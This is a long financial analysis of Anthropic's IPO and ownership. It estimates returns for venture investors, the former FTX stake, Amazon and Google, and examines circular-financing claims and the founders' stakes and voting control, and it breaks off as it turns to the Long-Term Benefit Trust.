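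Notable bought in the Series E, six months before the other two. It paid $5.61 a share, adjusted for the split, so at $83 its shares were worth 14.8 times as much. Anthropic did not name Notable when it announced that round, but its list of investors ended with "other new and existing investors", so the omission is only weak evidence that Notable did not take part.

GIC and Baillie Gifford first bought in the Series F. Even shares from that round were worth only 5.9 times their cost at the IPO price and 7.9 times at the first trade, the highest price of the opening days. The stock would have to reach about $211 for a Series F share to be worth 15 times its cost. GIC's total stake also fell short of that multiple, since 15 times its $4.5 billion cost would be $67.5 billion, more than four times what the stake was worth at the IPO.

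Notable's investment was also far smaller. Faisal reports that the firm invested about 10% of the US portion of a fund of just over $1 billion. That would be roughly $100 million, or less if much of the fund was meant for other countries. At 15 times, $100 million becomes $1.5 billion, so GIC made several times as much money as Notable even though GIC's multiple was about a fifth of Notable's.

Baillie Gifford invested $1.5 billion over three rounds, according to Faisal. Split equally between Series F, G and H, that investment would have been worth about $5.3 billion at the IPO price, or 3.5 times the original amount. The firm invests through several funds, and their results differ a lot. Before the IPO, City AM's *Baillie Gifford in line for Anthropic windfall* reported an analysis of three of the firm's investment trusts, which are publicly traded funds. Schiehallion and US Growth were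 on course for more than 5 times their initial investment, while Scottish Mortgage was on course only to double its money.

Scottish Mortgage had kept buying in later rounds at higher prices, which lowered its multiple, as it had Iconiq's. The analysis must have assumed, correctly, that Anthropic would list well above the Series H price, because at that price Series F shares were worth only 4.2 times their cost.

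On the first day of trading, at least four other venture firms were in line for multiples like Notable's, making 10 times their money or more, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*. To make 10 times their money at the IPO price, investors needed an average cost of $8.30 a share or less. The Series F price was $14.10, so these firms must have bought most of their shares in March 2025 or earlier.

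### Sequoia's figures don't add up

Sequoia was an early backer of OpenAI and first bought Anthropic shares only in early 2026. 金融界 reports that it invested $3 billion for about 1% of the company. At the IPO price, that stake would be worth $14 billion to $15 billion, almost five times what Sequoia invested.

Nobody could have made that return by buying in the Series G and H. If Sequoia had invested all $3 billion in the Series G, the cheaper round at $25.91 a share, it would have received 116 million shares, or 0.7% of the company after the Series H. The same amount invested in the Series H would have bought 0.3%. To own 1%, Sequoia would have had to pay about $18 a share on average.

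Sequoia would have had to invest nearly all of the money in February to hold 0.7%, which a source might have rounded up to "about 1%", but it was a lead investor in May. It may have bought cheaper shares from earlier holders or invested more than $3 billion. If it did neither, its stake was worth between $4.2 billion and $9.6 billion at the IPO price. An even split between the two rounds would make the stake worth $6.9 billion, which is 2.3 times the investment and about half of what the reported 1% implies.

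The reported totals for Iconiq and GIC pass the same test. For example, GIC would have ended up with just over 1% by investing $1 billion in the Series F, $2 billion in the Series G and $1.5 billion in the Series H. The problem with Sequoia's figures shows that someone used "about 1%" loosely, but it isn't a reason to reject the other figures in the October report.

### Why they paid prices that looked high

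At each round Anthropic cost two or three times as much as at the one before. Its revenue was growing faster still, so investors were paying less for each dollar of it:

| Sale of shares | Valuation | Annualised revenue around then | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series E, March 2025 | $61.5 billion | about $1 billion | about 60 |
| Series F, September 2025 | $183 billion | over $5 billion | about 37 |
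| Series G, February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Series H, May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| IPO, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 19 |

The revenue figures for the funding rounds come from Anthropic's own announcements, except the $14 billion, which comes from Faisal. The falling ratio makes the later investors look less reckless than the valuations alone suggest. It doesn't show that the company was cheap, because growth normally slows as a business gets larger, and investors should then pay less per dollar of revenue. At the 4 December price the ratio is back up to about 28, slightly above the ratio at which GIC and Coatue invested in February.

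Notable took the largest risk of the investors discussed here because it bought when Anthropic had the least revenue. Faisal says the purchase looked strange because DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released its R1 model weeks earlier and Anthropic was still behind OpenAI. In its 25 years, Notable had also never invested at a valuation close to $61.5 billion, and many of its fund's investors were puzzled.

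Notable's partners had noticed that developers were choosing Claude over OpenAI's ChatGPT about 70% of the time, the reverse of a year earlier. They also believed that companies would always want closed-source American models for their most important work. The revenue figures soon confirmed what the partners had noticed about developers. Their belief about American models is a forecast, and Chinese competition is still one of the main risks to the share price.

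GIC took longer to commit, studying Anthropic throughout 2024 but holding back until early 2025, when Emanuel met Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, at a restaurant in San Francisco. Rao showed him that each improvement in the models was bringing in more business customers. By the time GIC invested that September, Anthropic had released Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Emanuel told TechCrunch that the tool's popularity with developers was already visible by then. Anthropic said in its Series F announcement that Claude Code's annualised revenue was over $500 million and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

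GIC paid 2.5 times as much for a Series F share in September as it would have paid for a Series E share in March. But Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about fivefold over the first eight months of the year, so GIC had much better evidence to go on. A fund that always waits for such evidence will miss some gains but also avoid many companies that fail.

Baillie Gifford studied Anthropic even longer, for nearly two years. Lillian Li, who leads its US growth investments, said the firm invested once Anthropic was "executing consistently" and had strong revenue and "compelling gross margins". Gross margin is the part of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, which for an AI company are mostly computing.

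Iconiq and Sequoia gave their reasons in Anthropic's press releases, where investors don't express doubts. Divesh Makan, an Iconiq partner, cited what business leaders had told the firm about Claude's reliability, as well as a belief in Anthropic's values. Alfred Lin, a Sequoia partner, argued in May, without giving figures, that Claude was learning how businesses work from the complex tasks they gave it. If that is right, Claude should get harder to replace the longer a customer uses it, which would help justify a high price.

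Fund managers may also have invested to avoid embarrassment. Few large funds want to admit that they missed both OpenAI and Anthropic, Karan Mehandru of the venture firm Madrona told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A manager can more easily explain losing money on an expensive stock that everyone else bought than being the only one to miss its gains. This can't have been Sequoia's whole motive, because it already owned part of OpenAI.

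Outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason counted. Emanuel and Li gave TechCrunch their accounts after the investment had succeeded, and reporters don't ask funds that used the same reasoning to back a company that failed. Still, a careful investor could have checked at the time how fast Anthropic's revenue was growing, and GIC and Baillie Gifford both waited until that revenue was substantial. If fear of missing out had been their only reason, they would probably have bought sooner.

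Investors could put in this much money so late only because Anthropic sought so much. By September 2026 it had raised more than $130 billion from roughly 300 investors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, citing the data firm PitchBook. Facebook raised $2.4 billion before its 2012 IPO, less than half of what Iconiq alone has put into Anthropic.

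## Spark Capital, other early backers, Amazon and Google

Spark Capital, a US venture capital firm, invested $75 million in Anthropic in 2023. In October 2026 unnamed sources valued its stake at $7 billion, about 93 times what it had invested. Iconiq, which first invested in 2025, gained more in dollars, but its stake at the IPO price was worth only about 4 times what it had invested. Anthropic's first backers bought shares in 2021, and the largest of them no longer owned any by the IPO.

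### The 2021 backers: FTX and Eric Schmidt

Rich individuals provided much of Anthropic's early money. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the $124 million Series A in May 2021, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also invested, according to 虎嗅网's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026).

A few months later, Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX, invested four times as much, putting $500 million into the Series B through his trading firm, Alameda Research, for a stake of about 13.56%. Anthropic then had about 40 staff and had not released Claude. FTX later collapsed, and a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the Anthropic shares in two batches for $1.336 billion to repay FTX's creditors.

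The stake was 44.54 million preferred shares, or 445 million common shares after the September 2026 split. That makes it possible to work out what it would be worth now:

| | Price per share, adjusted for the split | Value of the stake | Multiple of FTX's $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase in 2021 | $1.12 | $0.5 billion | 1 |
| Estate's sale in 2024 | $3.00 | $1.3 billion | 2.7 |
| IPO price | $83 | $37 billion | 74 |
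| 4 December 2026 | about $126 | $56 billion | 112 |

EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) gives a much larger figure by multiplying the 7.84% that FTX still owned by 2024 by a $1.5 trillion valuation. The article acknowledges that this ignores later dilution. FTX's 445 million shares were 7.84% of about 5.7 billion, but they would be only 2.5% of the roughly 18 billion that exist now, so the estimate is about three times too high.

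The buyers of the FTX estate's stake have made about 28 times their money at the IPO price. They include Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried once worked, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The $35 billion is roughly the gain on the whole FTX stake, so Jane Street will get only part of it.

Grigera Naón's claim that the buyers paid "firesale prices" is partly hindsight. The estate's price valued Anthropic at about $17 billion, more than three times its valuation in 2023. The estate also had creditors waiting to be paid, and holding shares in a young AI company for another two years would have meant taking a large risk with their money.

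One buyer's reported gain looks too large. Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic* reports that Hussain Sajwani, chairman of the Dubai property developer DAMAC, paid $50 million for some of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024 and now values them at $3 billion. At the FTX estate's average sale price, $50 million would have bought about 17 million shares, worth $1.4 billion at the IPO price. Sajwani must have paid about half the average price, bought more shares elsewhere, or overestimated what his shares are worth.

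Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, still owns about 1% of Anthropic, according to earlier press reports that 金融界 repeats. One percent of the pre-offering shares would be worth about $14 billion at the IPO price and $21 billion on 4 December. That would make him one of the largest individual shareholders, though these values could easily be off by a few billion dollars because the 1% figure is approximate.

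Schmidt's cost isn't public, so outsiders can't calculate his multiple. Dilution cut the FTX stake to about a fifth of its original percentage before the IPO, so an investor from late 2021 who never bought again would have needed about 5% then to own 1% now. Schmidt therefore either owned a large part of the company early on or kept buying.

### Spark Capital's 93 times

By 2023 venture firms were investing too. Spark's $75 million was the largest check in its history, according to 金融界. The firm is the only venture investor known to have a seat on Anthropic's board, which its partner Yasmin Razavi holds. Ciobanu (2026) reports in *Povestea de succes a lui Yasmin Razavi, tânăra născută în Iran* that she has been the only outside investor on the board since the listing.

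The round was the Series C, at a valuation of about $5 billion. If the $75 million check was Spark's only purchase, its stake developed like this:

1. Spark started with $75 million ÷ $5 billion = 1.5% of the company.
2. A $7 billion stake at the $965 billion valuation is 0.73%, so dilution took away just over half of the original percentage.
3. The valuation rose 193-fold. Spark kept 48% of its percentage, and 193 × 0.48 gives the multiple of about 93.
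4. At the Series H price of $58.90 a share, $7 billion is 119 million shares.
5. At the IPO price, those shares were worth $9.9 billion, or 131 times the investment. At the 4 December price they were worth $15 billion, or 200 times.

虎嗅网's *好莱坞第一VC* (2026) gives the Series C valuation as $4.6 billion. That would raise Spark's starting stake to 1.6% and its dilution to 55%, but the multiple would stay the same because it depends only on the amount invested and the stake's current value.

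The problem with this calculation is that it implies Spark paid 63 cents a share, adjusted for the split, when FTX had paid $1.12 two years earlier at a lower valuation. FTX's percentages imply that Anthropic had about 3.3 billion shares in late 2021 and 5.7 billion in early 2024. If the share count at the Series C was between those two, the price was between $0.80 and $1.50 a share, and $75 million would have bought 50 million to 93 million shares. At the Series H price, these would be worth $3 billion to $5.5 billion, not $7 billion.

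The most likely explanation is that Spark bought more shares in later rounds, since a "largest single check" may not have been the only one. FTX's percentages may also have left out staff options, in which case there were more shares in 2023 and each cost less. Either way, $7 billion may well be the right value for Spark's stake, but 93 times is probably too high a return on everything Spark invested. For the 2023 investment alone, a return of about 40 to 70 times fits the share counts better.

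### Why Sound Ventures has a much lower multiple

Sound Ventures, founded by the talent manager Guy Oseary and the actor Ashton Kutcher, invested in the same round as Spark. It started with $35 million and added $400 million in later rounds. *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake* (John, 2026) puts its holding at roughly 0.5% of the company. At $7 billion, the stake is worth about 16 times the amount invested.

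Both firms thus have a reported $7 billion stake, but the two values aren't comparable. Spark's uses the $965 billion valuation from May, and Sound's uses the $1.4 trillion that Anthropic was aiming for in November. Half a percent is about 90 million shares, which puts the two on the same basis:

| | Spark Capital | Sound Ventures |
|---|---|---|
| Reported investment | $75 million | $435 million |
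| Shares implied | 119 million | 90 million |
| Value at $58.90, the Series H price | $7.0 billion (93 times) | $5.3 billion (12 times) |
| Value at $83, the IPO price | $9.9 billion (131 times) | $7.5 billion (17 times) |
| Value at about $126, 4 December | $15.0 billion (200 times) | $11.3 billion (26 times) |

Sound invested almost six times as much as Spark reportedly did but ended up with fewer shares, because 92% of its money went in after the Series C. If the 2023 price was $0.80 to $1.50 a share, Sound's first $35 million had grown 54 to 102 times by the IPO. Its remaining $400 million had grown 10 to 14 times.

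Sound was right to keep investing after its first check. The later money produced about half of its dollar gain at the low end of that price range and nearly three-quarters at the high end. Ten times one's money is an excellent result for a venture fund, though well below that of the 2023 purchase, and by the time Sound invested again it could see that Anthropic had a product people would pay for.

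Sound also could not have known in 2023 that Anthropic would do best, and its $240 million AI fund owned parts of both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to 虎嗅网, which cites Bloomberg, Kutcher thought more than one AI developer might succeed, so he backed both with their consent and kept information about the two separate. Splitting a fund this way reduces the loss if one company fails, but leaves less invested in whichever company does best.

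### Menlo, Lightspeed and Bessemer

Menlo Ventures also invested early, in 2023, when Anthropic had almost no revenue and looked like an underdog to OpenAI, according to 金融界. Menlo has put more than $1 billion into Anthropic in total, including a $500 million check that led the Series D and was the largest in the firm's history.

Menlo and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion of Anthropic stock at the IPO price, Dina reports, citing CNBC. Menlo had invested more than $1 billion, so its stake was worth at most about 25 times what it put in. A stake of that size was worth about $38 billion on 4 December.

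The earlier $14 billion estimate of Menlo's stake doesn't fully account for this figure. At the Series H price, $14 billion was 238 million shares, which would be worth just under $20 billion at $83 each. A $25 billion stake needs about 300 million shares. One count may include funds or special investment vehicles that the other leaves out. Both counts are consistent with the report that Menlo owns less than 2%, so we can't use that percentage to tell which is right.

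Lightspeed first invested in the Series D and then joined later rounds, according to an unnamed person cited by 金融界. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions only that it led the $3.5 billion round of March 2025, which was the Series E. These accounts may both be correct, but the claim about the Series D comes only from that unnamed source. Lightspeed's total investment is not public, and its multiple could be quite different from Menlo's even though their stakes have about the same value.

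The evidence for Bessemer Venture Partners is better because one of its partners, Byron Deeter, said on the record that the firm held about $10 billion of stock. Bessemer's investors had written in an April 2024 memo that they could lose some or all of their money if Anthropic missed its targets. The warning was reasonable at the time because Anthropic was still spending heavily on computing and most of its later growth was hard to foresee.

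### Who receives a venture fund's gain

Most of the gain reported for a venture firm belongs to its funds' outside investors, called limited partners, who supply nearly all of the capital. They are typically university endowments, foundations and pension funds. The firm's own partners choose the investments and keep part of the profit, known as carried interest.

The contracts are private, but 20% is a typical share for the partners. Assuming that Spark's partners get 20%, that Spark spent only the reported $75 million, and that it sold everything at the IPO price, the split would be:

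- sale of the shares: $9.86 billion
- return of the original $75 million to the fund's investors
- profit to divide: about $9.8 billion
- partners' 20%: about $2 billion
- outside investors' 80%: about $7.8 billion

The outside investors would get back about 105 times their money after the partners took their share, compared with 131 times before.

A real fund would calculate the partners' share from its total profit rather than from one company. If Spark's fund had lost $500 million on other investments, the partners would get $100 million less. If they had put their own money into the fund, they would also receive an investor's share of the profit. The outside investors would also have paid yearly management fees.

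Some press accounts of Sound Ventures don't separate the partners' gains from those of the fund's investors. 虎嗅网, for example, attributes a paper gain of about 40 billion yuan, roughly $6 billion, to Kutcher and Oseary. John notes that most of the stake belongs to the fund's investors and that Kutcher's part is undisclosed. At the IPO price the gain was about $7 billion, so a 20% share would be $1.4 billion, split among everyone entitled to the partners' profits. Kutcher left the firm earlier in 2026 but still advises it.

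Matt Murphy, a partner at Menlo, told CNBC that the firm's job was "to get dollars back into foundations and endowments". He said Menlo had delivered more than $1 billion in returns to each of more than five of its investors. If those returns include gains on Anthropic, much of the total was presumably still unrealized, as the company had listed only two days earlier.

### Amazon and Google

No venture firm owns nearly as much of Anthropic as Amazon or Google. Anthropic's filing before the IPO projected that Amazon would own 14.7% and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The final percentages were slightly lower, partly because Google had agreed to buy $10 billion of stock at the IPO price, which was $83 a share rather than the $74 assumed in the filing, so it received fewer shares.

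The table uses final share counts from Cape Fear Advisors and amounts invested from *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Money invested | about $18 billion | about $33 billion |
| Shares held after the offering | 1.94 billion | 1.77 billion |
| Part of shares outstanding | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Value at $83 | $161 billion | $147 billion |
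| Value at about $126, 4 December | $244 billion | $224 billion |

Together the stakes were worth $308 billion at the IPO price. Quiroz-Gutierrez's figure of $316 billion uses a price of about $85 from the second day of trading. Subtracting the $51 billion invested from $308 billion leaves a paper gain of about $257 billion, which Lichtenberg rounds to $260 billion.

That gain leaves out most of the convertible notes Amazon bought in 2023 and 2024, which are loans it can exchange for shares. The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). A dollar lent at the lower conversion price was worth about $40 at the IPO.

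Amazon converted some of the notes at the offering, but has yet to convert notes for another 1.55 billion shares, worth $128 billion at the IPO price. Amazon can convert these at the end of each quarter as long as it stays within a 12% ownership cap. Because Amazon already holds 14.6% of the shares outstanding, the cap is presumably a percentage of a larger share count. Anthropic would have to repay in cash any notes still unconverted when they fell due.

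If all the notes converted, Amazon would own 23.6% of the company, a stake worth $289 billion at the IPO price, or about 16 times what it invested. Google's multiple is 4.5, or about 6 excluding the $10 billion it invested at the IPO price. Amazon has done considerably better than Google, although their stakes look almost equal in the ownership table.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the venture firms'. Amazon's and Google's are based on the 13.2 billion shares outstanding at the offering, while Menlo's "less than 2%" is based on the fully diluted total. On the fully diluted count, Google has about 10% and Amazon, counting all its notes, has about 19%.

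Amazon and Google hold non-voting Class N stock, which generally converts to voting Class A stock when the owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A contract also caps Google's stake at 15%, according to Fortune (2026). Both companies get most of the financial benefit of ownership without control over a competitor.

Amazon and Google had already reported much of their gain to shareholders. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon's accounts for January to September 2026 include a $62.9 billion gain on its private holdings, most of it from Anthropic, and that Google's parent Alphabet had reported an unrealized gain of $117 billion. Liverance (2026), in *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion*, calculates that Amazon's stake at the IPO price was worth about $15 per Amazon share, or 5.5% of Amazon's market value. Amazon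 has said it is keeping the stake, so for now its shareholders can benefit only through Amazon's share price.

### Do Anthropic's suppliers pay for their own sales?

Amazon and Google also rent computing power to Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, whether or not it uses all the computing power it pays for. These commitments are about six times Amazon's investment in Anthropic and almost four times Google's.

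Critics call this arrangement circular financing. A supplier invests in a customer, the customer spends the money on the supplier's products, and the supplier reports higher sales. Investors may read those sales as proof of demand and bid up both companies' shares. The supplier then also records a gain on its stake in the customer. If too few outside customers appear, the sales and the gain can disappear at the same time.

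Some of Anthropic's contracts fit this description well. AMD, which makes AI chips, promised in its July supply agreement to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock, and its $2.5 billion purchase at the IPO counted towards that promise. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic for about $125 billion over five years and bought $1 billion of Anthropic stock. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Broadcom has also offered to lend Anthropic money to help pay this rent.

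The best reply is that Anthropic now takes in more from customers than it spends on computing. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in $1.72 for each dollar it spent on computing. By Mowshowitz's count, most of the money investors had put in was also still in Anthropic's accounts and had not gone back to the suppliers.

The suppliers' recent share purchases are also small compared with Anthropic's computing bills. The $26 billion that seven of them invested at the IPO would cover about eight months of computing at the third-quarter rate, or about 3% of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion in commitments. Anthropic must get nearly all the rest from customers, lenders or other investors.

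The charge of circular financing is mostly wrong about Anthropic's day-to-day spending now, but it was largely right a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2025, Dina reports, Anthropic earned only 68 cents for each dollar it spent on computing, so at least 32% of the computing bill had to come from investors or lenders. Amazon and Google were among the largest investors, and some of their money probably returned to them as cloud revenue.

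It could become right again if growth stalled, because revenue would fall short while the commitments stayed the same. Anthropic might then have to draw on Broadcom's financing or ask Google for more. Google's agreement still allows for another $10 billion, subject to conditions, according to Zinner. Suppliers would also have a reason to keep lending, since they would lose a customer and the value of their shares if Anthropic defaulted.

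Anthropic's buyers on the cloud companies' marketplaces are mostly outside businesses, so selling there doesn't by itself make its revenue circular. The cloud companies collect the buyers' payments and keep a fee. Some revenue may still come directly from Anthropic's investors, because the company lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as customers as well as distributors and competitors.

Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, raises a different objection. She told Axios in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. Anthropic's prospectus supports part of her concern. In it, the company warns that the cloud companies can see its prices and contract terms, and may prioritize their own needs when computing power is scarce. These conflicts would exist even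 if Anthropic paid all its bills with customer revenue.

Amazon, at least, could bear the high cost of Anthropic failing, and it depends on Anthropic much less than Anthropic depends on it. Liverance puts the $110 billion contract at about $11 billion a year, or 6% of the current annual revenue of Amazon's cloud business.

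## The seven co-founders: nearly equal stakes and majority control

Anthropic's seven co-founders control a majority of the shareholder vote, although together they own slightly fewer shares than either Amazon or Google, which both hold non-voting stock. The seven left OpenAI to start Anthropic in January 2021. Each now has about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the IPO price and $30 billion on 4 December.

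These stakes are much better documented than the venture firms', because Anthropic had to list the co-founders' holdings in its S-1. The table uses the S-1's share counts, as of 30 September 2026. Lichtenberg calculated the values at the Series H price of $58.90 and at the $2 trillion valuation that some people expected in October.

| Co-founder | Role | Shares (millions) | At $58.90 | At $83, the IPO price | At about $126, 4 December | At a $2 trillion valuation |
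|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 244.2 | $14.4 billion | $20.3 billion | $30.8 billion | $28.8 billion |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability research | 242.9 | $14.3 billion | $20.2 billion | $30.6 billion | $28.7 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 242.4 | $14.3 billion | $20.1 billion | $30.5 billion | $28.6 billion |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | 242.3 | $14.3 billion | $20.1 billion | $30.5 billion | $28.6 billion |
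| Daniela Amodei | President and board chair | 241.4 | $14.2 billion | $20.0 billion | $30.4 billion | $28.5 billion |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 240.6 | $14.2 billion | $20.0 billion | $30.3 billion | $28.4 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 231.8 | $13.7 billion | $19.2 billion | $29.2 billion | $27.4 billion |
| All seven | | 1,686 | $99 billion | $140 billion | $212 billion | $199 billion |

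The figures in the $2 trillion column use a price of about $118 a share, which is that valuation divided by the 16.9 billion shares that existed before the offering. This leaves out the 1.4 billion shares that Anthropic has sold since, so the figures are about 8% too high. The 4 December price was above even $118.

All seven were billionaires long before the IPO. A stake of 240 million shares was worth $1.3 billion at the Series E price in March 2025 and $14.1 billion at the Series H price in May 2026. The IPO price added $5.8 billion, so about 70% of each fortune by then had come from the private rounds. About two weeks of trading added another $10 billion.

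At $83 a share, each founder was about as rich as Rupert Murdoch and his family combined, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*. Almost all of this wealth is still on paper.

### What the share counts include

Ownership tables in SEC filings include both the shares a person already has and those the person can get within 60 days. Each founder's count therefore includes 2,185,400 options and 639,500 RSUs, along with stock owned personally or by a trust.

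The values in the table are slightly too high because they don't subtract the fixed price a founder must pay to exercise options, which the ownership table doesn't give. Options and RSUs together make up only 1.2% of a typical holding, so nearly all of each founder's stake is stock the founder already owned.

Daniela Amodei's count also includes about 264,500 options and RSUs that belong to her spouse. Dario Amodei's count excludes 4.6 million shares that he had moved to donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that take irrevocable donations. He no longer owns those shares but still votes them under proxy agreements, so Anthropic lists him with 245 million in total. Including the donated shares would move him from sixth place to first.

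This shows how gifts can make stakes that started out equal slightly unequal. An earlier gift or sale might also explain why McCandlish has about 5% fewer shares than Brown.

### Why Benjamin Mann isn't on the list

Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and the company acknowledges in its S-1 that people often call him a co-founder. But it reserves the term for the seven members of Founder LLC, which holds the founders' controlling vote, and Mann is not a member. The ownership table doesn't list him either, so the size of his stake isn't public.

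Mann could own as much as each of the seven co-founders in the table without appearing in it. Each of them has less than 2% of the shares outstanding, far below the 5% threshold for disclosure. The Amodeis had to be listed because they are directors and executives, and the other five were presumably listed because they were selling shares in the offering. If Mann does own as much, the press lists of seven $20 billion fortunes should include an eighth.

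### Equal pay for seven founders

The stakes are nearly equal because Anthropic has kept the founders' pay equal. It states in the S-1 that "each co-founder is paid equal compensation" (quoted in Gerut, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*). The filing gives pay figures only for Dario and Daniela Amodei, the two founders Anthropic counts as executive officers. The other five have the same numbers of options and soon-to-vest RSUs as one another, which suggests that they received the same awards.

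In 2025 the Amodeis each earned a salary of $654,167, plus stock and options that the filing values at about $13 million. Gerut calculates that those awards would be worth about $330 million at a $2 trillion valuation. The filing's figure is much lower because companies report awards at their value on the day of the grant. The two figures imply that Anthropic valued a share at under $5, which is plausible for early 2025, when Series E investors were paying $5.61 a share for preferred stock.

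A month earlier, Reuters had put Dario Amodei's 2025 pay at nearly $18 million, based on a draft of the filing (reprinted by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, 2026). Gerut's figures add up to less than $14 million. Her article may leave out some benefits, or Anthropic may have changed the number before the filing became public.

Both siblings' salaries rose to $1.4 million in July 2026. Anthropic also granted each of them about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million RSUs in February, and another 537,000 RSUs in July. The RSUs turn into shares in quarterly instalments over several years, as long as the Amodeis stay at the company. At the 4 December price, the RSUs alone are worth about $370 million.

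That is a huge pay package by most standards, but it matters little to people who already own 240 million shares. A rise of about $1.50 in the share price adds as much to a founder's wealth as all the RSUs granted in 2026, and a rise of one cent adds more than a year's salary.

Robin Ferracone, founder of the pay consultancy Farient Advisors, told Gerut that giving all founders the same amount is unusual, and that seven is a relatively large number of founders. She said companies that start this way usually move away from it as awards vest and pay comes to depend on each person's job. Anthropic was still making equal grants in its sixth year, so the equality looks like a deliberate policy.

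By Gerut's account, the Amodeis' RSUs depend only on an IPO and continued employment, so they contain no separate bonus for raising the company's value. SpaceX, by contrast, granted its chief executive, Elon Musk, 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards in the months before its June 2026 IPO. Musk gets them only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and meets other goals, which include a human colony on Mars for one award and data centres in space for the other. Gerut estimates that the awards could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion, over three times what all seven Anthropic founders' stakes were worth on 4 December.

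### What the founders sold in the IPO

Each founder sold about 3.38 million shares in the IPO for about $280 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. That was about 1.4% of a typical holding. Seven sales of that size total 23.7 million shares, almost exactly the 23.6 million that Anthropic reported for all existing holders, so the founders were the only existing owners who sold a significant number of shares in the offering.

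The seven received just under $2 billion in total, before tax and the banks' fees. This is the only part of their IPO gain that they have clearly turned into cash, and they have agreed to wait longer than most other holders before selling more.

Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the founders' remaining stakes at 237 million to 241 million shares each. That range fits six of the seven, but based on the S-1, McCandlish should have about 228 million left. Either Anthropic later revised his count or the range leaves him out.

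### How a tenth of the shares gives a majority of the votes

The founders own about 9% of Anthropic on a fully diluted basis. Without special rights, they would be influential shareholders, but outsiders could easily outvote them.

Anthropic began changing this a few months before the IPO. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported a plan to give the founders extra votes for the first time, partly to protect them from shareholder pressure, citing two people familiar with the plan. In September, the company was asking shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Palantir, a US software company, also gives its founders special voting rights.

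The arrangement works like this:

1. The seven founders are the members of Founder LLC, and each has one vote in it.
2. Founder LLC owns Anthropic's only Class F share. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters but no claim on the company's money.
3. Holders of Class A stock, the kind that trades on the Nasdaq, divide the other 49.9% in proportion to their shares.
4. A majority of Founder LLC's members decides how to vote the Class F share. Four founders can therefore win a general vote even if every Class A holder votes against them, as Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out.
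5. The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, elects the other four.

If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F vote follows the Class A vote. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If Class A holders vote 70% in favour, Founder LLC must split its 50.1% of the votes in the same proportion, and the proposal passes with 70% overall. Other shareholders therefore have a real say only when the founders are divided in this way.

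The founders also hold about 21% of the Class A shares, which gives them another 10 or 11 percentage points of the general vote. Together with the Class F share, this gives the seven about 61% when they all vote the same way.

The founders' Class A vote will shrink as they sell or give away stock, but their 50.1% Class F vote won't, and new share issues won't dilute it. A founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Class F vote ends only when Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days.

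Founder control is common. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that 41% of US IPOs in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Anthropic's founders, however, can give away nearly all their wealth and keep control. In most companies with more than one class of stock, founders who give away enough shares eventually lose control, because the extra votes come with shares that have economic value.

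Ritter also found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This is poor evidence that founder control improves results, because the founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand control.

Venture investors lost some formal power in the change. Before the IPO, holders of preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. Shareholders now fill all three seats outside the Trust's control in a general vote, so the founders can decide whether she stays.

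### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The Trust also has a special share, Class T, which it uses to elect and remove most of Anthropic's directors. The share carries no general vote and never expires. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, meaning they don't gain when the share price rises.

Four people were serving as trustees at the time of the IPO, with a fifth seat empty:

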